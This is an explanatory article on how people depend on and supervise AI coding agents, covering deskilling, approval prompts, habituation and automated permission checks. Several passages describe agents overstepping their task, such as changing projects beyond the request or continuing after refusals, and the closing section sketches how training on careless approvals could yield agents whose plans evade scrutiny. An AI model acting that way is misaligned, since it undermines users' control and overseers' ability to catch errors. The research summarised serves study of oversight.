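# Human dependence on AI agents in everyday work: reliance, skill and control

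## What it means to depend on an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as files, programs and web services. Companies began to sell agents widely at the end of 2024, and people now give them work that they used to do themselves, from repairing software to organising meetings. Research on human dependence on agents studies which decisions people hand over, how well they check the results, which skills they keep, and how they would manage if they lost access to the agent. Psychologists and engineers were already asking most of these questions about autopilots and automated chemical plants around 1980.

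### A bug report, from complaint to repair

Suppose the checkout page of an online shop crashes whenever a customer enters a discount code. A developer at the shop reports the bug on GitHub, a platform where programmers store code and review each other's changes, and assigns it to the platform's coding agent. According to GitHub, the agent turns the report into a checklist and opens a pull request, a proposed code change that someone reviews before accepting it. The agent edits the code, runs any automated tests, ticks off the checklist and asks for a review. A person can then approve the change, comment on it or ask the agent to revise it. The developer who reported the bug cannot give the final approval, so a colleague has to.

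This sequence is a workflow, meaning the steps, people and tools that regularly get a piece of work done. To delegate is to hand over a task along with the choices it involves, as the developer does here. Nobody told the agent which file to open, or whether to repair the discount calculation or just reject the faulty code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to a rival coding agent, says users don't need to specify such details.

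People can delegate work to an AI agent to different degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) calls the user at the lowest level an "operator", who does most of the deciding and planning while the agent helps on request, an arrangement that suits people who are still building a skill. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026) gives a scale for software work. At the lowest level, the agent only suggests changes. At the next, it makes changes but asks before doing anything consequential. Above that, the user gives it a bounded task with a definition of "done". At the highest level, a manager agent distributes work among other agents and involves people only for exceptions.

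Reliance means acting on what a system produces, or letting it act, whether or not that is wise. The colleague who accepts the pull request relies on the agent. Overreliance means relying on a system when it is wrong or when one's own judgement would have done better. If the agent stopped the crash by silently dropping the discount, and the colleague accepted the change because the tests passed, that is overreliance. The colleague would have approved a good repair in the same way, so an observer who sees only the approval cannot identify overreliance without knowing whether the repair was right.

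Control is the ability to set an agent's goals and limits, notice what it does, and stop or correct it. Oversight is the activity of monitoring and correcting the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines oversight as the mechanisms by which people "monitor, validate, intervene in, or override" an automated system. A person can have control and never use it. GitHub assures its users that they are in control the entire time, because they decide what to assign, what to approve and what to change. Those decisions cover setting goals and correcting the agent, but noticing what it did depends on someone reading its changes.

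Some actions also cannot be undone. Users of Anthropic's agent can stop its work at once with one key and restore edited files with a command, but the program cannot undo a change to a remote database or a live website. Users have to set limits on such actions beforehand. They can require the agent to ask permission before an action (an approval prompt) or let it act without asking each time (auto-approve).

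### Agents, chatbots and detection tools

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the research and finds no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. Researchers use the term both for a program that calls a single tool and for one that pursues a long objective alone, so a result about "agents" may hold for one but not the other.

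In practice, an AI agent differs from other AI software because it can use tools. According to Anthropic, its model Claude can only respond with text unless it has tools. When an agent uses them, every action returns information that shapes the next one. An agent told to fix failing tests might run them, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. A chatbot given the same problem would explain the likely cause and perhaps write corrected code, which the developer would have to paste in and try out. Software that marks a possible tumour on the screen during a colonoscopy does even less, leaving the doctor to examine the spot and decide what to do about it.

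*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that automation can take over, each to a greater or lesser extent: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

| Function | Detection tool | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Doctor steers the camera, tool scans the picture | Developer pastes in the error message | Agent searches files and runs tests |
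| Analysing it | Tool marks a spot, doctor judges it | Chatbot explains the likely cause | Agent traces the cause |
| Choosing an action | Doctor | Chatbot suggests, developer chooses | Agent |
| Carrying it out | Doctor | Developer | Agent |

The chatbot column is simplified, since many chatbots now search the web. The agent column matters most because an agent can take over all four functions. In the GitHub workflow, people still write the request and accept the result, but a team can automate much of that too. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes a routine that checks a feedback channel for bug reports every hour and sends agents to fix each bug and review the fix, without asking for permission.

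*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same progression as a transfer of control. On its scale, people who use a multi-step agent still determine which functions exist, while the system determines which of them to use, when and how. At the top level, the system writes new code and runs it. A coding agent comes close to that level because its job is to write and run code, but limits such as permissions and human review keep it below.

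Overseeing an AI agent is different from overseeing other AI tools. With a detection tool, a person has one output to check. A chatbot's answer is harder to check because there is often no single correct version to compare it with. Mitchell and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that an agent produces many intermediate steps, faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Some of those steps have already changed something by the time a person looks.

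### Measuring dependence by withdrawal

People can use an AI agent heavily without depending on it. A developer who sends forty bugs a week to an agent may be able to fix all of them alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in real conversations, also bases its criteria for dependence on what happens when the AI is unavailable. A user who still functions normally without it counts as not dependent, however often they use it.

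Dependence is being worse off when the system goes away, and the drop in what a person or organisation can do measures it. Let B be a person's unaided output before they adopted the agent, A their output with the agent, and U their unaided output afterwards. The drop is A − U, and it splits into two parts:

A − U = (A − B) + (B − U)

A − B is the gain forgone, the extra output that is lost when the agent is unavailable. B − U is the skill lost. If a developer closed 10 cases a day before adoption (B), closes 16 with the agent (A) and closes 8 when it is switched off (U), then switching it off reduces output by 8 cases a day, of which 6 are forgone gain and 2 are lost skill.

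Only those 2 cases are deskilling, the loss of a skill because a system now does the work. The other 6 involve no loss of ability; a carpenter loses output in the same way when the power saw breaks. Reports of outages can therefore overstate the loss of skill if they give only the drop in output. This developer's output halves overnight, from 16 to 8, but their ability has fallen by only a fifth. The skill term can also be negative. If the developer had learned from the agent's repairs and could now close 12 cases alone, the drop would be only 4.

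B is hard to obtain. A team has records of A and can observe U by switching its agent off, but once nobody works unaided, no test can recover what people could do before they started using the agent. Old records help only if the cases have stayed equally hard. Researchers who want B have to measure it beforehand, as *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) did with a pretest in an experiment. Participants who had asked the AI assistant for direct answers later did worse unaided than in their own pretest. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* mentions a before-and-after comparison in medicine, where doctors' tumour detection fell after months of AI-assisted colonoscopy, although their tool was not an agent.

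Even a perfect measurement of B is misleading for newcomers. Suppose a trainee can close 3 cases a day on arrival and, after a year with the agent, 4 without it. The formula gives a small gain. But if a year of unaided practice would have brought the trainee to 9, the shortfall is 5 cases a day. This is skill non-formation, in which a person fails to acquire a skill because a system did the work they would have practiced on from the start. To detect it, researchers need a comparison group that learned without the system.

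B − U would include the effects of disrupted work habits as well as any lost skill. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of AI chat services in South Korea to do without them for four working days. The participants put tasks off, accepted rougher writing and misjudged how long things would take. Several found it awkward to ask other people for help. Oh and colleagues interpret these problems as signs that people had reorganised their work around the service, and argue against treating them as a decline in skill. Yet all ten participants said that using the services had impeded their skills, and one junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". The study has no measurement from before adoption, so it cannot establish how much of the difficulty came from disrupted habits and how much from lost skill.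 A few weeks of unaided work would probably repair the habits sooner than the skill, so a value of U taken on the first morning of an outage is likely to overstate deskilling.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The developer in the example still looks at code every day, so it is not obvious why any skill should fade. The classic explanation is in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She was writing about industrial plants and flight decks, where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by.

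She starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the system and taking over when something abnormal happens.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while a beginner overshoots and swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. Knowledge also weakens, because people easily retrieve only what they retrieve often, and they build a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing the result. An operator who steps in during an emergency also has no time to get a feel for what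 the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this.

The operator takes over when something has gone wrong, and so needs more skill than average to handle the rare, hard cases that automation leaves. But automation has removed the routine cases that used to provide practice.

People also have difficulty monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. And if the computer is used because it decides better and faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge also worries that the first supervisors of an automated plant are former manual operators, who rely on skills their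 successors will never have had the chance to learn. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

Her paper argues from scattered earlier studies, and later experiments support part of the argument. A pooled analysis of 18 experiments found that a higher "degree of automation" (DOA) improved performance while the automation worked but worsened it when the automation failed and people had to step in. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall farther. The harm seemed most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions, as every agent does. In 2019, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the effect holds in complex real workplaces. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack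 Effect*, replying that the two critics had not properly tested it. The pattern in experiments is therefore better established than the size of the effect in an actual control room or office.

Not all of Bainbridge's argument applies to agents. Much of it assumes that the operator may have only seconds to act, and she grants that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A colleague reviewing a pull request can usually take an afternoon. But her point about practice still applies, because a developer who has not traced a fault in a year is out of practice however much time they have for the repair.

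## How users hand over control as they gain experience

New users of a coding agent usually approve its actions one at a time. As they get used to it, many answer fewer prompts and make larger decisions instead, such as permitting a whole class of commands or accepting a plan. It is harder to tell whether they also become better supervisors.

### From single actions to finished work

Suppose the developer from the online shop uses an agent on their own computer to fix the discount-code crash. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent originally required approval by default for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). With these settings, the developer approves a test run, then an edit, then another test run. The agent waits for each answer, so the developer can easily stop a mistake but cannot leave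 the desk.

A developer who has approved the same test command ten times can tell the agent to stop asking about it. This standing permission covers future uses that the developer has not seen, but it can be limited. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists a mode for accepting file edits, and users can add rules that permit or block particular tools. According to Anthropic, a blocking rule applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission checks. The developer could let the tests run without approval and still block the tool that connects to the customer database.

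The developer can also approve a plan. The agent first reads the code, then proposes changes, such as correcting the discount calculation and adding a test for it. People seem to take plans more seriously than prompts, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of prompts. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on a system that adjusts how often an agent checks in, found in a survey that 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones. But a plan leaves out most of the commands the agent will run to carry it out, and *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites evidence that users trust plausible plans when they shouldn't.

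Finally, the developer can let the agent work and inspect only the result. This catches faults in the code but misses actions that leave no trace there. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data and that reading a file can expose a password.

Developers combine these methods, and how much they hand over depends more on the person than on the kind of work. Wu and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in their answers, compared with 2% for differences between activities. The researchers did not follow developers over time, so the survey cannot show how a developer came to grant more autonomy.

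### Anthropic's usage data

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares users with different levels of experience. It draws on millions of interactions from two sources. The company could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but could see only individual tool calls on its public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. For privacy reasons, the researchers relied on Claude to classify things like the difficulty of a task instead of reading the sessions themselves.

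Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran Claude Code on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. This rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

Auto-approve use may rise with experience partly because people who keep using the tool differ from those who stop. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to use auto-approve from the start. Averages at each level of experience cannot separate this effect from trust growing steadily, which is how Anthropic interprets the gradual rise.

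Between October 2025 and January 2026, the turn length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across releases of new models. Anthropic thinks this suggests that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also trusting the agent with more ambitious work. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled.

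In later data from Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which covers companies' use of Claude Code in spring 2026, the median turn lasted 1 minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. These times include idle time, so a long turn may not involve many decisions. One agent in the sample ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process.

The agent also ends turns by asking for help. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), and in 11% of cases it stopped to get approval before an action.

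An independent dataset shows the opposite pattern, with users stopping the agent more often than it stops itself. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to make their logs public. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. These developers are early adopters who chose to be logged, so they may work differently from Anthropic's customers, but the comparison still casts doubt on whether the agent generally stops itself more often. Interruptions are also only a small part of supervision in this dataset. For roughly 46% of prompts, users rejected or corrected the work, or reported a failure, after the agent had finished its turn.

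Inside Anthropic, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The company treats this fall as a sign that the agent needs less help, and attributes the rise in interruptions among customers partly to active monitoring. Both explanations may be right. If so, good supervision can involve more interventions in one group and fewer in another, which makes the number of interventions a poor measure of supervision.

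### Do experienced users supervise better?

Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee agents, but in a different way. New users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next step. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps with a better sense of when to do so. The rise in interruptions as users gain experience is consistent with this explanation.

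They also fit a less favourable one, because experienced users may have longer turns. What matters for catching mistakes is how often people step in relative to what the agent does:

interruptions per 100 actions = 100 × share of turns interrupted ÷ actions per turn

If a new user's agent takes 5 actions per turn and an experienced user's takes 20, then 100 actions take 20 turns for the new user and 5 for the experienced user. At interruption rates of 5% and 9% of turns, the new user interrupts once on average and the experienced user 0.45 times. The experienced user interrupts a larger share of turns but steps in less than half as often for the same amount of work.

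The 5 and 20 are invented, but real figures show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found about 5 actions per prompt when the user seemed a novice at the task and 12 when they seemed an expert. With 12 actions, a 9% interruption rate gives 0.75 interruptions per 100 actions. The break-even point is 9 actions per turn. However, the study measured expertise in the task rather than experience with the agent, so experienced users could average more or fewer than 9 actions per turn.

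Fewer interruptions per action would not prove that supervision had got worse, because the agent may also be making fewer errors. Suppose each interruption stops one serious error. A new user whose agent makes 2 such errors per 100 actions interrupts once and catches half of them. An experienced user interrupts 0.45 times per 100 actions, which catches 90% of the errors if clearer instructions have cut them to 0.5, but under a quarter if the agent still makes 2. Many real interruptions stop no error. In Anthropic's February data, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

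Survey evidence suggests that people who give agents more autonomy may not compensate with other forms of oversight. Wu and colleagues found that developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review when prompted. This held for 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action they tested. More autonomy was not associated with greater use of safeguards in any of 110 combinations. However, the results are self-reported, and 57% of the same developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

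*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that people who had experienced a given kind of failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than people who considered it plausible but had not experienced it. They may have learned that such failures are manageable. But people can only report failures they noticed, so the experienced group will tend to have encountered the more noticeable ones.

To settle the question, researchers would need to count the errors users missed as well as those they caught. They would need to follow the same users from their first sessions onward, on tasks of similar difficulty, and have someone else identify the agent's serious errors. They could then calculate the share each user caught, and how many of those the user caught before the damage was done. They would also need to count needless interruptions, since a user who stops the agent at every turn catches every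 error but gets little work out of it. Researchers could plant known errors to see which ones users miss. Anthropic did this with one dangerous command per session in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, but it tested responses to approval prompts and did not compare new users with people who had monitored agents for months.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that as code reviewers gained experience, they approved more agent-written code and commented on it less. The study had no measure of the code's quality, so it could not rule out that the agents had simply improved.

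### How practitioners decide what to permit

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they make these decisions. The researchers interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same patterns appeared more widely. Of the survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Just under half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. Most looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%). Almost all were more willing to grant read-only access, but 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data. About two-thirds (67.3%) were less likely to permit an action that did not fit what they had asked for.

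A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones and "after that, I stopped caring". Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, would ship the code without reading it if it passed a test. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and that a permission system should not treat it as proof that the user wants the same decision automated. This is a problem for tools that learn from past approvals, because a click doesn't show whether the user was confident or tired.

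The effect of refusing an agent's request was not always clear either. One interviewee refused several requests while an agent was fixing a fault. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach complied with the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it also changed others, which its permissions allowed but the task did not include. Interviewees wanted better records of what an agent had done, and 57.9% of survey respondents wanted a lasting log.

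### When the default changes

Some of the change Anthropic measured in February may have come from the product's default setting. Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed this, so new users supervised that way whether or not they preferred to. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the move to auto-approve may just be users adjusting the tool to their preferences.

In March 2026 the company introduced auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with an automated check. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, examines each action before it runs and lets the safe ones go ahead. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, which Osmani describes as passing the final approval to a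 separate reviewer agent.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change with evidence that people approve nearly all prompts and that auto mode's classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did in an experiment with testers. Users who had set a different default kept it, and enterprise customers still had to opt in then. In late October the company began extending the default to most of its other Claude apps on the same three plans. Anthropic's own staff had already switched, and Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes them as saying that "almost every single person" at the company uses auto mode.

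The new default makes the February figures hard to update. In February, full auto-approve meant that a user had chosen to let the agent act without prompts, but a session in auto mode may mean only that the user kept the default settings. The new default also changes how people start. Developers who joined in 2025 saw hundreds of small actions before deciding which ones to stop checking. New developers can begin with long, mostly unprompted runs, so they may have had little practice judging individual commands when a risky one needs a decision. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

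## How well people check what agents do

An approval prompt protects users only if they notice when a request is harmful. In experiments from 2026, people stopped between one in seven and three in four of the unsafe actions researchers showed them. They did best when they had few decisions to make and could see the consequences of each, but people who work with a coding agent all day rarely have either advantage.

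### Why checking weakens

Most prompts are for harmless actions, so careful reading rarely finds a problem. Suppose the developer from the online shop gets 200 prompts a day and 1 in 1,000 is for a dangerous action. With these invented figures, a dangerous request would come about once every five working days. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed people as they judged an agent's requests. The median decision took 16 seconds with a short description of the action and 39 seconds with a full log of what the agent had done before. At those speeds, the developer would spend just under an hour a day on prompts with short descriptions and just over two hours with full logs. Reading every log would take more than ten hours for each dangerous request.

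The developer may decide that skimming is worth the risk. But people also respond less to things they see often, without deciding to. Prompts that are nearly always harmless encourage this habituation.

Even an attentive user may not have enough information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but, if approved, permits whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to the problem in 31 of the reports, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking.

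Sometimes an agent's request contains no sign of danger. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Only someone who knows what went into the file can tell that sending it breaks the instruction.

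In one study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a short description approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 43.3% for those who saw the exact details of the action, and 32.5% for those who saw the user's original instruction and the full log. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, plus a sentence stating what the action would lead to, and approved 24.2%. Approval of legitimate requests fell much less, from 91.7% to 85.8%, so the extra information did more than make people refuse more often. The sample was small, and the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. But the volunteers had little time to fall into a habit of approving requests over only twelve decisions, which suggests that missing context alone can make a check fail.

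People also monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments. The problem affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not solve it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who use agents are always in this position, because they pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe. When a prompt appears, the developer has to stop thinking about discount codes and work out what a command might delete.

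### A precedent from flight simulation

Psychologists studied divided attention of this kind long before anyone used AI agents. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a flight-simulation experiment that she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the instruments were always right.

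The aid did not flag 6 of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. The students followed this bad advice 3.92 times on average, and 23.1% followed it every time. Accepting an automated suggestion against other evidence is called automation bias.

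These students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. But those who felt it relieved them of responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds. Knowing that a system makes mistakes is therefore not enough to make people check it. In a later experiment, adding a second crew member did not reduce the errors either.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the group without it, because the aid helped them far more often than it misled them. Removing it would have prevented the errors it caused, but students would have made more errors of their own. A company faces a similar trade-off when it replaces approval prompts with an automated check, and the better choice depends on how many dangerous actions each would catch.

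### Anthropic's experiment with a planted command

Anthropic measured both rates before it changed Claude Code's default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was interested in their approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

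Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, so adding their review to the check would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943 and left 110 unblocked.

Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. After 50 or more prompts, this fell to about 5%, while the check's performance stayed the same. Habituation is a plausible explanation, but tiredness or a wish to finish would have a similar effect. Anthropic does not report whether it placed the command at random. If it did not, some of the fall may be due to differences between testers, since people who click quickly get through more prompts.

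In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if 1 prompt in 1,000 were dangerous. Users reject 39% of plans, but this does not prove that they check plans more carefully. They can reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, whereas they seldom have a reason to refuse a test run.

Users' settings are better evidence that approval prompts provide little protection. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off, and 62% of users have at some point turned prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. About 48% of active command-line users have a standing rule that allows practically any command. Many risky commands therefore never trigger a prompt, so these users can't catch them by reading prompts carefully.

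### How far the result generalises

The testers were not protecting their own work, and someone whose customer database is at stake might read more carefully. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product to justify a decision about it. Its evidence from real use has a different weakness, because users chose how to supervise. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in them. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes. If people follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if people review as well as the check does.

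People did much better in an independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached, while allowing 94.1% of those the task required.

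Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan described every action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient involved. Participants made only 18 decisions, and more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal. They also responded to the likely consequences. Only 21% approved a public post saying the user was travelling, while 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport. The 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment is therefore not a fixed limit on human attention, but it may still be closer to what happens in programming, where prompts are frequent, technical and nearly always harmless.

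An earlier evaluation, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the automated check also has gaps, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent did more than the user had allowed. The check usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

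When users leave the limits of a task unstated, the automated check may miss far more. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the check approved 13 of 24 actions outside the intended limits, and that two rival products did worse. The check can recognise a command that would be destructive in almost any project, but it has more trouble when the danger depends on what the user meant.

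### What the rates mean in working days

These percentages are easier to compare as the time between failures:

days between failures = 1 ÷ (prompts per day × share dangerous × share missed)

The developer's agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and 1 in 1,000 of those requests is dangerous. If nobody checks them, one dangerous action gets through every 5 days on average. The table applies the miss rates from the different studies to this example.

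| Who checks, and what | Share missed | Days between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 5 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | 5 |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 86% | 6 |
| Automated check, limits left unstated (Yang and colleagues) | 54% | 9 |
| People judging plainly worded actions (Yan) | 40% | 12 |
| Automated check, real overreaching actions | 17% | 29 |
| Automated check, planted commands | 11% | 45 |

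A developer who answers 200 prompts a day and catches dangerous ones at the testers' overall rate adds less than one day to the time between failures. The automated check extends that time to about 45 days. Different assumptions about the number of prompts or the share of dangerous ones would change both intervals, but the check would still let through about an eighth as many dangerous prompts as the developer. This advantage depends on the kind of danger, and the check does worse than Yan's participants when users have not stated their limits. Because the rows come from different tasks, they can't be used to rank people against software in general.

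The check also raises false alarms. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which would be 0.8 a day for this developer. It would correctly block only about 0.18 dangerous actions a day, so roughly four in five blocks would be mistaken. A developer who had to approve or reject every blocked action would still see mostly harmless requests, but only about one request a day instead of 200.

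### Reviewers who approve more over time

People also check an agent's work when it submits a finished pull request. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu and colleagues used public records from January to July 2025 to study 11,429 reviews of coding agents' pull requests by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least 10. They sorted the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time, and the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the least experienced group to 42.4% in the most experienced. The overall rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

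Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think this delay reflects longer queues, not slower reading, and conclude that habituation under a growing workload fits the pattern best.

If the agents had simply improved, reviewers would also have approved more and found less to comment on. Yu and colleagues tried several ways to tell the explanations apart:

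- **Size:** The typical pull request did not get smaller, so reviewers were probably not just getting easier work.
- **Experience and date:** The number of reviews a person had done predicted approval better than the date did. If better agents were the cause, the date should matter more. But each person's experience grows as the months pass, so the two are hard to separate.
- **Human code:** In January, reviewers approved agents' pull requests less often than those written by people in the same projects. By June they approved them about 10 percentage points more often, because approval of human code had fallen. This rules out a general lowering of standards, but better agents would produce the same result.
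- **Several agents:** Reviewers who worked with more than one agent became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts. Progress by a single agent cannot explain that, although all of these products received updates during the year.

A follow-up in September 2026 weakens the case for habituation. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, analysed the same reviews and confirmed the rise in approvals, but found no decline in the quality of the comments. Experienced reviewers used as varied a vocabulary as before, referred to the code as specifically and asked for changes as often. Their comments averaged 17.5 words, compared with 17.6 at the start. They did write fewer comments, perhaps because they read some changes properly and approved others without checking them carefully, or because they read everything and found fewer faults.

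The two studies show that reviewers changed their behaviour, but not that they missed more errors, because neither counted the defects found after approval. Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence for habituation, because testers missed more planted commands later in a session even though the commands were no safer. Both explanations could be true of code review, since a reviewer may be right to trust an agent with routine changes and still be unprepared for the rare one that does serious damage.

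Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions. Following a plan as an agent carries it out is also harder than judging a page of results. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to form reliable habits. Reviewers of agent-written code did adapt within months, but nobody has shown that they adapted well.

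### How careless approvals could affect training

Careless approvals might also influence how future agents behave. Mitchell and colleagues start from the fact that companies commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge agents by what users do, such as whether they reject the result. If tired users approve plans because the plans sound confident, and a developer treats those approvals as signs of success, training will favour confident-sounding plans. The next version of the agent might write smoother summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim. Users would then find it harder to notice problems, and their approvals would become an even worse guide to quality.

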